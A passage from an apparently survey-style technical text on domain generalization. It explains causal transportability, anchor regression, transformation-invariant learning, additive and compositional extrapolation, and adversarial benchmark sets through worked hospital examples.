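*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) extends these diagrams to pairs of populations. A *selection diagram* adds nodes labelled S, with an arrow to every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. The strong assumptions are the missing arrows. If no S node points to recovery, for example, then recovery depends on its causes in the same way in both populations. If S nodes point to every variable, the populations need not share any mechanism, and no finding carries over.

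One of their examples concerns a treatment trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply in New York. It has three variables: age, treatment and recovery. Age affects both who seeks treatment and how well the treatment works, and the only S arrow points to age. Suppose the treatment cures 80% of young patients and 40% of old ones. Los Angeles is 70% young, so the treatment would cure 68% of patients there. If New York is 40% young, the figure there is

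0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 40% = 56%.

The trial supplies the cure rates and New York's population records supply the weights. A target quantity is *transportable* if the diagram and the available data determine it uniquely, as they do here.

A different diagram can require a different formula. Suppose the researchers recorded language proficiency instead of age, and proficiency has no effect on treatment or recovery. In Los Angeles, 20% of the young and 90% of the old are proficient. New York has the same age distribution and differs only in that 60% of its young people are proficient. The treatment would then cure 68% of people in New York, as it does in Los Angeles. Reweighting the Los Angeles results by proficiency would wrongly give about 61%, because most proficient people are old in Los Angeles but young in New York.

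Pearl and Bareinboim derive such formulas with *do-calculus*, three rules for rewriting probabilities about interventions. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) reports that this method is complete for causal effects, meaning that if no sequence of these rules leads to a formula, the data and the diagram do not determine the effect.

The same reasoning applies to a classifier's error, and sometimes the target needs to supply no data at all. Suppose the target shares with hospital A the mechanism that determines who is ill, and with hospital B the mechanism that turns illness into a test result. No hidden factor affects both. At A, 10% of patients are ill. At B, the test misses 20% of the ill and is falsely positive for 5% of the healthy. At the target, the rule "ill if the test is positive" then has an error of

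0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5% = 6.5%.

The target need not be a mixture of A and B, or close to either. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives a similar example about the effects of actions, where observations from one source and experiments from another together determine a result in the target.

### Bounding an error that the diagram leaves open

If a mechanism in the target domain differs from that mechanism in every source, the diagram may still limit the error. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 4% of young patients and 14% of old ones, and only the age distribution can change. Without any data on ages in the target domain, the classifier's error there could be anything from 4% to 14%, so the guarantee is an error of at most 14%.

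*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) turns this idea into a general method. Its upper bound on target error is the highest error under any set of causal models that reproduces the source data and agrees with the selection diagram. No smaller upper bound would be valid under the same assumptions.

There are infinitely many such models, but if every variable has finitely many values, a finite number of patient types is enough to represent them. Suppose the variables are treatment and recovery, and an unmeasured factor, severity, affects both. Each patient always recovers, never recovers, recovers only if treated, or recovers only if untreated. Each of these four groups divides into patients who get the treatment and patients who don't, which makes eight types. A hospital is then described by the share of its patients in each type. The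 source records and the diagram impose linear equations on these shares, and the error is a linear function of them, so linear programming, a standard optimization method, can find the maximum error.

One of the paper's examples, retold with patients, shows how bad the maximum can be. The classifier predicts that a patient recovers if and only if untreated. It is wrong for about 10% of patients at hospital A and 5% at hospital B. The target has A's mechanism for recovery and B's mechanism for treatment. These are A's records:

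| Hospital A | Recovers | Does not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 5% | 72% |
| Untreated | 18% | 5% |

These records are compatible with a treatment that has no effect on anyone, in which case 23% of patients always recover and 77% never do. B treats 14% of its patients, so the target does too. If those 14% are all among the 23% who always recover, the classifier is wrong about them and about the 77% who go untreated and never recover. Its error on the target is then 91%, although it did well at both sources.

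The result depends on the values in the source data. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a case where the pattern of changes is the same but the bounds still allow a useful classifier without any target data.

Listing types soon becomes impractical, because a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes has 2^1024 types. For larger problems, Jalaldoust and colleagues use Neural-TR, an algorithm that represents each mechanism with a neural network. If two domains share a mechanism, their networks for it have the same weights. Training adjusts the networks to fit the source data while making the classifier's error in the target domain as high as possible. Neural-TR estimates any transportable part of the target directly from a source, which leaves fewer networks to train.

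A search of this kind can stop before it reaches the maximum and so understate the worst case. This seems to have happened in the example above. Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst-case error of about 18% for this classifier, but the hospital with an error of 91% satisfies all their constraints. Their theorem guarantees a valid bound only if the search finds the maximum.

### Searching for the best worst case

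Jalaldoust and colleagues also look for the classifier whose worst-case error is lowest. Their method, Causal Robust Optimization (CRO), repeats three steps:

1. Use Neural-TR to find the possible target on which the current classifier does worst.
2. Generate data from that target and add them to a collection.
3. Retrain the classifier to minimize its highest error over the collection.

CRO stops when the retrained classifier's error on the new worst target is at most δ higher than its highest error on the targets in the collection. All the targets in the collection are possible, so that highest error is no greater than the best achievable worst-case error. The classifier's worst-case error is therefore within δ of the best achievable. This argument also assumes that the first step finds the worst target.

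In one simulation, a label has ten causes. A marker shares a hidden cause with the label, and a symptom equals the label for 90% of patients and the marker for the rest. The mechanisms for the ten causes and the marker can change, but the symptom's mechanism is fixed.

| Classifier based on | Error at source 1 | Error at source 2 | Error at one target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and marker | 1% | 4% | 49% |
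| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Symptom only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

CRO selected the symptom, which neither causes the label nor gives the lowest source error. Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst-case error of 5% for this choice, but the correct figure is about 10%, which occurs in a target domain where the marker nearly always disagrees with the label. This is still half the error of using the causes.

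A simulation of Alzheimer's disease gave a similar result. Blood pressure is one of the causes of the disease in the diagram. When the mechanism for blood pressure could change, predictors that used blood pressure fell to chance level in the worst case, and a predictor based on a symptom did better. Whether to rely on causes or symptoms therefore depends on which mechanisms can change.

On Colored MNIST, the diagram allows only the choice of colour for each label to change. The worst target gives each label whichever colour the classifier handles less well. Neural-TR estimated worst-case errors of about 95% for pooled training, 90% for group DRO and 65% for invariant risk minimization. CRO's worst-case error was about 25%, which is the best possible and matches that of a network trained on greyscale images. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the diagram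 gives CRO information that the other methods lack. They also say it is hard to reason about images and text in causal terms. Colored MNIST has a known diagram because researchers generated the data from one.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, replace the detailed diagram with a linear model and a limit on how far the target can shift. Suppose a drug raises heart rate, and sicker patients both have faster hearts and get more of the drug. Nobody records severity. Half the patients come from a hospital that gives one unit more than average, and half from one that gives one unit less. Let A be 1 or −1 depending on the hospital, let severity H be a standard normal variable independent of A, and measure dose X and heart rate Y as deviations from average:

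X = A + H and Y = X + H.

A linear predictor bX makes an error of

Y − bX = (1 − b)A + (2 − b)H.

Within one hospital, the best slope is 2 because a higher dose also indicates a sicker patient. Comparing the two hospitals' averages gives a slope of 1, the drug's actual effect. Training on the pooled data gives a slope of 1.5.

Now consider a target hospital that gives v units more than average. Its mean squared error is (2 − b)² + v²(1 − b)². If v² is at most g, the worst case is

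(2 − b)² + g(1 − b)².

The source data are enough to compute this. The first term is the variance of the errors within each hospital, and the second is g times the average of the two hospitals' squared mean errors. Anchor regression minimizes this sum, which gives b = (2 + g)/(1 + g). For g = 9, b is 1.1 and the worst-case error is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, compared with 2.5 for the pooled slope.

| Slope | Error at the sources (v = ±1) | Error at v = 3 | Error at v = 6 |
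|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (within hospitals) | 1 | 9 | 36 |
| 1.5 (pooled) | 0.5 | 2.5 | 9.25 |
| 1.1 (anchor regression, g = 9) | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.17 |
| 1 (causal effect) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Protecting against larger shifts reduces accuracy at hospitals similar to the source hospitals. Setting g to 1 gives pooled training, and as g grows, the slope in this example approaches the causal effect.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the general result for linear models with any number of variables, including hidden ones. The variable that distinguishes the sources, here A, is the *anchor*. For any linear predictor, the penalized source error equals the highest error over a set of shifted targets, because a shift in a linear system changes the average prediction error but not the spread around it. The guarantee also covers shifts in the outcome or the hidden variables if the anchor affects them directly.

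The guarantee covers only shifts in directions along which the sources' averages already differ. The averages of three hospitals can differ in at most two independent directions. In the drug example, average severity is the same at both sources, so the guarantee of 0.90 doesn't apply to a change in severity. If a new hospital prescribes like the average of the two but has patients who are three units sicker, a slope of b has error 10(2 − b)². The error is 8.1 for anchor regression, 10 for the causal slope and 2.5 for the pooled slope, which reverses the ranking. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a similar example in which the causal slope does worse than the pooled one for shifts of any size in the hidden variable.

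Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study shifts in directions that don't vary across the sources. Suppose the source hospitals differ in how they prescribe one drug but not a second. The source data then can't separate the second drug's effect from the severity of the patients who get it. Unless that effect is bounded, every predictor has an unlimited worst-case error at a hospital that prescribes the second drug differently. If it is bounded, one can minimize the highest error over all permitted shifts and all models that fit the source data. Kostin and colleagues prove that earlier robust methods, including anchor regression, can have a higher worst-case error than this minimum. On gene-expression data, the disadvantage of those methods grew with the share of test data from unseen conditions.

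The analyst also has to choose g, and each value corresponds exactly to one set of shifts (*Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, 2020). Choosing g = 9 in the drug example means assuming that the target's average dose is at most three times as far from the overall average as the sources' doses are. Data from the two source hospitals can't confirm this assumption.

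Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, applied the method to 400,000 patients from nine intensive-care databases on three continents. They predicted circulatory failure, kidney failure and two related blood values. For their main tests, they held out three databases, including one from a children's hospital, that they expected to differ most from the rest. Anchor methods improved performance on unseen databases, especially the least similar ones. This is better evidence than a toy example, but some of the models used decision trees, and the linear guarantee doesn't apply to those.

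### When the best worst case can be found

In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) ask when source data determine a predictor with the lowest possible worst-case error, at least approximately. In their model, the outcome is a function f of the inputs plus noise, and hidden factors can link the noise to the inputs. In the drug example, f is the drug's effect and severity is the hidden factor. A target hospital can change how patients' doses are determined, but f and the noise stay the same.

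If at least one possible target hospital assigns doses without regard to severity, f has the lowest worst-case error. Its mean squared error equals the noise variance at every target, and no predictor can do better at the hospital that ignores severity. If severity influences the dose in the same way at every target as at the sources, another predictor may do better than f, as in the example with slope 1.1.

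In both settings, the source data determine the smallest possible worst-case error if they determine f and the target's doses stay within the sources' range. If the doses go outside that range, the form of f must also determine its values there, as a straight line does. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if f can instead be any continuous function, every predictor's worst-case error can exceed the smallest possible one by an arbitrarily large amount.

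A limit on the slope of f gives a result in between. Suppose f changes by at most K per unit of dose, the target's doses go at most δ beyond the sources' range, and the noise has variance V. If at least one target ignores severity, a predictor that equals f within the range and obeys the same slope limit has a worst-case error within

4δ²K² + 4δK√V

of the best. With K = V = 1, this is 0.44 for δ = 0.1 and 8 for δ = 1, so the bound is useful only close to the source data.

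Two other impossibility results concern changes in how the doses arise. First, if doses can depend on severity in a new way in the target, the source data may not determine the best predictor even when they determine f. Second, when the anchor is a category such as the hospital's identity, no source represents a new hospital, and without further assumptions that hospital could move doses outside the known range. Anchor regression avoids this second problem by assuming a linear model and limiting the strength of the shifts.

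Christiansen and colleagues also show that a predictor that is optimal for one set of targets can do worse than f outside that set. In the drug example, the slope of 1.1 is better than the causal slope for dose shifts up to about 4.4 and worse for larger ones.

### What can test a diagram

Data can refute some of a diagram's implications. In the earlier fever example, viral load raises temperature, which raises heart rate, and nothing else connects the three. Viral load and heart rate should then be unrelated among patients with the same temperature. If enough records show that they are related, the diagram is wrong.

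The diagram may be wrong even if viral load and heart rate are unrelated among patients with the same temperature. The same independence holds if heart rate affects temperature and temperature affects viral load, or if temperature affects both of the others. Records of these three variables from one hospital can't generally distinguish these diagrams, but they have different consequences for prediction. Suppose the task is to predict temperature, and only the mechanism for heart rate changes at the target. In the original diagram, a rule that uses viral load still works as before, but one that uses heart rate may not. If both arrows are reversed, heart rate causes temperature, so the rule that uses heart rate still works as before. The rule that uses viral load may fail, because a change in heart rates changes how common each temperature is, which can change the temperature to expect at a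 given viral load.

Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point about their example. Any data that fit the diagram with language proficiency also fit the diagram that replaces it with age, but one diagram gives a cure rate of 68% in New York and the other gives 61%.

No number of source records can show where a new hospital will differ. Unlabelled target records help only a little. They can reveal that two measured variables are related differently at the target, but the cause might be a changed mechanism or a changed hidden factor. The correct formula can depend on which it is. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore rely on background knowledge to place the S arrows, and they admit that this demands more than drawing a diagram for one population.

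Someone who is unsure whether a mechanism changes can add an S arrow to it and recalculate the bound. This allows more possible targets, so the bound can only stay the same or rise. For the test with an error of 6.5%, adding an arrow to illness raises the bound to 20%, because every patient at the target might be ill. Adding an arrow to the test result raises it to 100%.

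## Known transformations and functions that extrapolate

Two kinds of assumption broader than the linear models in the previous section also allow guarantees for inputs unlike any in the source domains. One describes how inputs change between domains, for example through rotation or different lighting. The other restricts the form of the true function, so that its values on the source domains determine its values elsewhere.

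### Domains that differ by a transformation

Laboratories stain tissue before photographing it, and the colours vary from hospital to hospital. The stain changes the image but not whether the tissue contains a tumour. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, describe such differences with a function G(x, e), which turns an underlying image x into the image hospital e would record. They assume hospitals differ only in e, so the underlying mix of tissue and the share of tumours are the same everywhere.

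A classifier f is *G-invariant* if f(G(x, e)) = f(x) for every hospital e and almost every image x. Its error at hospital e is then

Pr[f(G(x, e)) ≠ y] = Pr[f(x) ≠ y],

which is the same for every e. The learner no longer has to minimize the highest error over all possible hospitals. It can minimize a single error, subject to the constraint that f is G-invariant.

Approximate invariance also bounds the error on target domains. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 8% of images at a source hospital, and switching to any other hospital's stain changes its answer for at most 2% of them. It can be wrong about a restained image only if it was wrong about the original or its answer changed, so its error at any hospital is at most 10%. The bound fails if the transformation can change the correct label, as when rotating a handwritten 6 by 180° makes it a 9. It can also fail if the target hospital has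 a different mix of patients.

### Training with a learned transformation

Nobody has a formula for how stains vary, so Robey and colleagues learn G from the source images. They train a network that splits each image into content and style, and can redraw the content in another style. The classifier's training then repeats four steps:

1. Redraw each image in a batch with a randomly chosen style.
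2. Measure the classifier's loss on the original images, and the average distance between its predictions for the original and redrawn versions.
3. Adjust the classifier to reduce the loss plus λ times that distance.
4. Raise λ if the distance exceeds a tolerance γ, and lower it otherwise.

They prove that the optimal value of an idealized version of this training problem is close to the lowest loss of any G-invariant predictor. The gap has three parts, which shrink with a smaller tolerance, a more flexible network and more images. None of them depends on how many hospitals took part in training, although the training problem imposes invariance only for those hospitals. If those hospitals all use the same stain, the constraint rules out nothing, so a classifier can satisfy it and still fail under another stain. The result therefore helps a new hospital only if the transformations used in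 training represent its stain too.

On Camelyon17, a collection of about 400,000 tissue images from several hospitals, the method correctly classified 94.8% of images from an unseen hospital, compared with 73.3% for pooled training. Most of the gain came from varying colour and brightness. The learned transformation also did better than five standard ways of altering images. On satellite images, the gain was only one percentage point (52.3% against 51.3%). On PACS, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 85.2% when sketches were the unseen domain but fell from 83.2% to 80.6% when paintings were.

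Colored MNIST breaks the theory's assumptions, because there the colour depends on the label. The method still worked, because the learned transformation turns a red 5 into a green 5 and the constraint makes the classifier treat them alike. These are the accuracies in the domain where colour is misleading, with 75% the best possible:

| Use of the learned transformation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (pooled training) | 10.0% |
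| Redrawn images added to the training data | 22.5% |
| Invariance penalty with a fixed λ | 27.2% |
| Invariance constraint with an adjustable λ | 63.5% |

The fixed penalty beat the adjustable one on one of the other two domains (73.7% against 68.4%), so the ranking varies by domain. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the method again and still limits the theory to covariate shift, though it applies the algorithm more widely.

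### Guarantees for a set of transformations

If the transformations are known, ordinary learning theory needs little change. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, start from one source distribution D and a set of transformations that leave labels unchanged. Each transformation t produces a possible target t(D). The learner can apply t to its own labelled images and measure

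err(h, t(D)) = Pr[h(t(x)) ≠ y]

without any data from the target. It then picks the classifier whose highest measured error over all the transformations is lowest. For this to work, the measured errors must be accurate for every pair of a classifier and a transformation at once. Such a pair is itself a classifier, "transform the image, then apply h", so the usual theorem applies to the class of all these combinations. If that class has VC dimension v, on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/ε² source images are enough. With probability 1 − δ, the chosen classifier's worst error over the transformations is then within ε of the best achievable.

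For K transformations, v is at most on the order of d + log K, where d is the VC dimension of the original class. Going from ten transformations to a thousand therefore adds little to this bound, whereas collecting data from a thousand separate hospitals is expensive. Montasser and colleagues attribute the difference to knowing the transformations, since one labelled image then yields an example for every transformation.

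Linear transformations, which include rotations and masking, can require no extra images even if there are infinitely many of them. If a network's first layer can be any linear map W, then applying W after a linear transformation t gives another linear map, so the combined classifier is already in the class. But in general, v can be far larger than d. There are classes with VC dimension 1 for which v is as large as desired, and any learner that returns a classifier from the class needs v images, up to a constant factor.

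A common shortcut, *data augmentation*, is to add transformed copies of the training data and then train as usual. This works if some classifier in the class makes no mistakes under any transformation. Otherwise it minimizes the average error over transformations and can leave a high error on one of them, as pooled training can for hospitals. Montasser and colleagues instead retrain repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the transformations on which the current classifier does badly. Their method needs a finite list of transformations. Suppose a healthy patient's lab value is 5, and other hospitals' instruments add any whole number to it. A learner that tries only additions up to 100 might return "ill if the value exceeds 105", which misclassifies this patient whenever an instrument adds more than 100.

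Knowing the transformations can also reduce the number of labels a learner needs within the source domain. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022) prove in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances* that the relevant dimension counts at most one version of each image. A class that can label four rotations of each of 1,000 images in every possible way has a VC dimension of at least 4,000, but if rotation never changes the label, there are only 1,000 labels to learn. Data augmentation achieves part of this reduction, though for some classes another method needs fewer labels.

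Shao and colleagues also describe a case where augmentation hurts. Land birds always appear on land, waterbirds always appear on water, and the hypothesis class contains only two rules, both based on the background. One original photograph is enough to pick the right rule. After augmentation, every bird appears on both backgrounds and each rule is wrong half the time, so the number of photographs needed grows in proportion to the number of distinct birds. Augmentation counts as harmful here because they measure error on the source distribution. In a target domain with the backgrounds swapped, the rule that is correct on the source would misclassify every bird.

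### When the relevant transformations are unknown

A learner that doesn't know which transformations the target permits could guard against a long list of them, but a single hopeless entry can spoil the result. Montasser and colleagues give an example with three classifiers:

| Classifier | Error under t1 | Error under t2 | Error under t3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1% | 1% | 49% |
| h2 | 1% | 49% | 49% |
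| h3 | 49% | 49% | 49% |

All three classifiers have the same worst error, so min-max training may return h3. Their alternative is to choose the classifier whose measured error is at most ε under as many transformations as possible. With enough source data, its true error is at most 3ε under at least k transformations, where k is the largest number under which any single classifier in the class has an error of at most ε/3. In the example, with ε = 3%, the chosen classifier has an error of at most 9% under at least two of the three transformations.

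The learner can also identify those two from the source data by measuring its error under each transformation, but it can't determine from that data whether the target is t3. If it has some idea of which transformations are likely, it can weight them accordingly, and the theorem then guarantees low error on transformations that carry a large share of the total weight. Choosing the weights again requires outside knowledge of the target.

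### Testing a transformation model

A learned transformation G can be tested on pairs of source hospitals. If G can turn hospital A's images into hospital B's, a classifier trained to tell the redrawn images from B's real ones should do no better than chance. But if half the images at each hospital show tumours, a transformation that also swaps tumours and healthy tissue would pass this test, because the redrawn images as a whole would still match B's. Comparing images with the same label exposes the mistake, since images redrawn from A's tumours would look like B's healthy tissue. Holding one source hospital out of training and testing G there shows whether G extends to at least one new hospital.

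How much the assumption restricts the target depends on the limits on G. Montasser and colleagues point out that, under mild conditions, for any two input distributions, some transformation turns one into the other. Saying that two hospitals differ by a transformation therefore restricts nothing until we specify which transformations are possible and assume that they preserve the labels. Unlabelled target images can show that the new stain lies outside the range of G, but we need labelled ones to show that the same appearance still means the same diagnosis.

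### Additive functions

Without a transformation that leads back to familiar inputs, a guarantee has to come from the form of the function. Suppose patients with neither diabetes nor heart failure stay in hospital for 2 days on average, those with only diabetes for 5 days, and those with only heart failure for 7. No source patient has both. Write f(x1, x2) for the average stay, where x1 is 1 for heart failure and x2 is 1 for diabetes. Then

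f(0,0) = 2, f(0,1) = 5 and f(1,0) = 7.

If f is *additive*, meaning f(x1, x2) = f1(x1) + f2(x2), heart failure adds 5 days whether or not the patient has diabetes, so f(1,1) = 5 + 7 − 2 = 10. The convex-hull guarantees don't apply because no mixture of the sources contains a patient with both conditions, but the additive form still determines f(1,1).

Adding an interaction term c·x1·x2 doesn't change the fit in the three source groups, where the term is zero, but it changes the average stay for patients with both conditions from 10 to 10 + c. If the conditions aggravate each other and c is 6, the correct average is 16. Data from more patients in the same three groups, however many, would not help determine c.

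Ordinary neural networks aren't restricted to such a form. In *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, Dong and Ma (2022) prove that, under mild conditions, a pair of two-layer networks can agree perfectly on the source and differ greatly outside it. A trained network's behavior there depends on its design. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* shows that networks built from standard piecewise-linear ReLU units quickly become linear in every direction away from the origin, so they can't extrapolate most nonlinear functions.

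### Familiar features in new combinations

Dong and Ma study target domains where each feature takes familiar values but the features appear in new combinations. On the west coast of the United States, for example, the rainy season coincides with the winter cold, but on the east coast it doesn't. A model trained on one coast to predict lightning from rain and temperature would receive familiar values of both on the other coast, but in pairs that were rare or absent in its training data.

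For two features with finitely many values, they prove that if the learned function and the true one are both additive, then

squared error on the target ≤ (2r/λ) × squared error on the source.

Here squared error is the mean squared difference between the two functions. The number r is the largest factor by which any single feature value is more common at the target than at the source. The number λ measures how well the pairs of values that occur at the source link the features. It is an eigenvalue computed from the table of how often each pair occurs there.

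The difference between the two functions is again a sum g1(x1) + g2(x2), and its square is at most 2g1² + 2g2². The average of this bound depends only on how often each value of x1 and each value of x2 occurs, so it is at most r times as large on the target as on the source. g1 and g2 could both be large on the source and still cancel, but after a suitable constant is shifted from one to the other, the source average of g1² + g2² is at most 1/λ times the source error, which is the average of (g1 + g2)².

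In the hospital example, suppose the three groups are equally common at the source and every target patient has both conditions. Then λ is 0.5 and r is 3, so the squared error can grow by a factor of at most 12. The exact worst case is a factor of 9, which occurs when the three source estimates are each off by 0.1 days in the most harmful directions, putting the fourth off by 0.3 days.

Extrapolation can fail even when every value of each feature appears in the source data. Suppose instead that source patients have either neither condition, with a stay of 2 days, or both, with a stay of 10. Additivity then implies only that f(0,1) and f(1,0) add up to 12. They could be 5 and 7, or 1 and 11. Here λ is zero, and the theorem gives no guarantee. If 1% of source patients have exactly one condition, split evenly between the two, and the rest are split evenly between neither and both, λ is 0.02.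 At a hospital where each condition is as common as before but every patient has exactly one, the squared error can be 100 times as large as on the source, which is exactly the theorem's bound.

A similar theorem covers features with Gaussian distributions, provided that each feature has the same distribution in the source and target domains and that no feature is an exact linear function of the others. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) considers models that add a simple function of one feature to a complex function of another and are trained on pooled data. In the most favourable case, the error bound grows only with the shift in the second feature's own distribution, so a change in the correlation between the two features does not increase the bound.

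Checking each of these conditions requires different data. Source inputs determine λ, and unlabelled target data determine r. Additivity can be tested only for combinations that appear in the sources. If lengths of stay have a standard deviation of 4 days, about 250 patients in each of the four groups would determine c to within one day, with 95% confidence. With no patients in the fourth group, the data do not constrain c. Finding no interaction between other pairs of conditions makes additivity more plausible for this pair but does not prove it. Even if a function is additive in every pair of three conditions, there can be an extra effect when all three occur together.

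If the true function is only nearly additive, Dong and Ma's bound has an extra term for how far the function departs from additivity, averaged over the source and the target. The target's contribution to that term can't be measured in advance.

### Compositional generalization

Addition is the simplest way to combine parts whose separate effects are known. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, allow more general functions of the form

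f(z1, …, zK) = C(φ1(z1), …, φK(zK)).

In their example, z1 and z2 describe the position, shape, size and colour of two small figures, φ1 and φ2 each draw one figure, and C lays one drawing over the other. They prove that a model that matches f exactly on the source also matches it on every new combination of the same figures, under these main conditions:

- The model has the same structure as f and uses the correct C, though it may learn the φ functions from data.
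- Every value of each zk that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.
- The source combinations vary enough to reveal each φk completely. If one figure partly hides another, for instance, each pixel of the hidden one must be visible in at least one combination.
- C and the φ functions are smooth enough, and the model's φ functions agree with the true ones at one starting point.

The proof works out how each φk changes as zk changes, then adds up these changes from the starting point.

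In their experiment, one figure stayed fixed in each training image while the other varied. An ordinary network given the true descriptions reproduced these images with an R² of 0.948, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, but its R² over all combinations was −0.500. A network with the correct C scored 0.957 on the training combinations and 0.951 over all of them.

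The theorem requires C to be known, and the source data may not be enough to verify it. For example, on a black background, adding two drawings together and laying one over the other produce identical images unless the figures overlap, which may never happen in training. The theorem also assumes an exact fit, so unlike the additive bound, it doesn't show how much a small source error can grow. Finally, the model produces an image from descriptions, whereas a diagnostic classifier has to work in the opposite direction. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) studies models that infer the objects from an image. It proves that a decoder that draws each object separately and sums the results extends correctly to new combinations if it already draws each object correctly.

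### Learning interactions from single effects

Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, show that the data can determine an interaction even when every training example has only one active factor. They replace additivity with an assumption about noise. In the simplest version of their model,

Y = g(b1x1 + b2x2 + noise),

where g is an increasing function. The noise enters before g does, an idea they take from *Engression* (2023). Differences between patients with the same x1 and x2 therefore show how g behaves over a range of values.

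For example, suppose the median stay is 2 days for patients with neither condition, 5 for those with diabetes and 7 for those with heart failure, and that the middle half of patients with neither condition stay 1 to 4 days. If conditions and noise both add days, the middle half stay 4 to 7 days with diabetes and 6 to 9 with heart failure, and the median for patients with both conditions is 10. If g is exponential, the effects of conditions and noise multiply instead, so the ranges are 2.5 to 10 and 3.5 to 14, and the median for both is 2 × 2.5 × 3.5 = 17.5. We can therefore distinguish the two versions by the spread within the three observed groups.

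But stays might vary more among sicker patients for some unrelated reason, while the medians still add up to 10. The three groups would look the same, so the conclusion depends on an assumption about noise that data from these groups can't confirm. The full model adds a separate effect for each factor and can contain several interaction terms. Šola and colleagues usually use one, and they acknowledge that data with one active factor at a time don't easily show whether using the wrong number of terms does harm. Their neural networks don't enforce every assumption in the theorem. The researchers tested the method on screens of drug combinations, where the pairs left out of training can later be measured.

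*Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) treats each intervention, such as silencing a gene, as a shift in a hidden space where shifts add up. Under further conditions, the data determine the effect of any new intervention whose shift is a linear combination of the observed ones. For example, data from silencing two genes separately determine the effect of silencing both, but not the effect of silencing a third gene whose shift isn't a linear combination of the first two.

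Extrapolation beyond the range of a single feature can sometimes be treated as a new combination of familiar parts. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu et al., 2023) describes a target input as a training example plus the difference between the two. If the source doses run from 0 to 10, a dose of 12 is a known dose of 9 plus a difference of 3, which is also familiar because many pairs of source doses are 3 apart. The guarantee depends on an assumption about how the starting dose and the difference combine, and source pairs can test that assumption only for totals up to 10. For targets further away, *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) chains several such steps. The errors compounded, so four steps gave a larger error than three, but standard models did much worse at the same distances.

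## Targets with no stated relation to the sources

The guarantees so far all assume some relation between the target and the sources, such as a short distance, a shared population or an unchanged mechanism. *Rural Readiness*, by Dwork and colleagues, studies *adversarial domain generalization*, which assumes no such relation. An adversary may choose both the source hospitals and the target, and the learner must return its classifier without any data from the target.

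Suppose some classifier has an error of at most α on every population of interest. Deng and colleagues asked whether a learner with data from only some of those populations can find a classifier whose error is at most some larger β on all of them. In general it can't, because the source data may contain no information about a very different population. Dwork and colleagues therefore ask the learner only to do as well as the source evidence allows.

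### The benchmark set

Their one assumption concerns the sources. Some classifier f* in the class has an error of at most α on each of them:

err(f*, Di) ≤ α for every source Di.

f* doesn't have to be the best classifier at any single hospital, and it may do badly at the target. For some β above α, the *benchmark set* consists of every classifier in the class whose error is at most β on every source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's classifier h must satisfy

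err(h, T) ≤ (highest error on T of any classifier in the benchmark set) + ε

for every possible target T, where ε is a small allowance.

For example, let β be 10%, and suppose the class contains three classifiers that rely on different information:

| Classifier relies on | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Hospital D | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
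| Ward | 4% | 4% | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| Admission note | 3% | 6% | 18% | 15% | 40% |

If only A and B supply data, all three classifiers are in the benchmark set, and the guarantee for the new hospital is 40% plus ε. Adding data from C rules out the classifier that uses the admission note, which lowers the bound to 25%. Adding data from D as well rules out the one that uses the ward, which lowers it to 6%. If C and D had been copies of A and B, the bound would have stayed at 40%. The learner has no access to the last column, so it cannot determine which of these bounds it has achieved.

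The guarantee can also be too weak to be useful. If every diagnosis at the new hospital were reversed, the blood test would be wrong for 94% of patients there, and the bound would be 94% even with data from all four sources. This is intended, because no learner can be guaranteed to have a low error both with and without the reversal. A bound that depends on the target can be correct in both cases because it can be low in one and high in the other.

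The requirement compares h with the worst classifier in the benchmark set because the source data give no reason to prefer one member to another. It is still restrictive, since one classifier must satisfy it for every target. Suppose the benchmark set is finite and h is not in it. Then h disagrees with each member on at least one input. Consider a target that contains only these inputs, labelled so that h is always wrong. Each member is right on at least one of them, so h has an error of 100% and every member has a lower one. If ε is zero, h must therefore belong to the benchmark set.

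How quickly the set shrinks depends on the sources. Yang and colleagues prove that a finite class shrinks to the true rule after finitely many fully labelled, noiseless domains, as long as the sequence of domains eventually covers all inputs. Their result on small classes showed that the number of domains needed can be arbitrarily large.

Finite data may never narrow an infinite class to one rule. Suppose the class contains the rule "no one is ill" and, for each of infinitely many types of patient, the rule "only this type is ill". If no one is ill, then after any finite set of types has been observed, infinitely many false rules still fit the data. At a hospital that treats only one unseen type, the rule that only this type is ill is wrong about every patient.

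### The relaxed benchmark

A classifier that does well at 99 of 100 source hospitals may be almost as trustworthy as one that does well at all 100, particularly if some hospitals' records are abnormal. The *relaxed benchmark set* therefore contains every classifier whose error is at most β on all but a fraction γ of the sources. The *strict* benchmark set contains only those whose error is at most β on every source.

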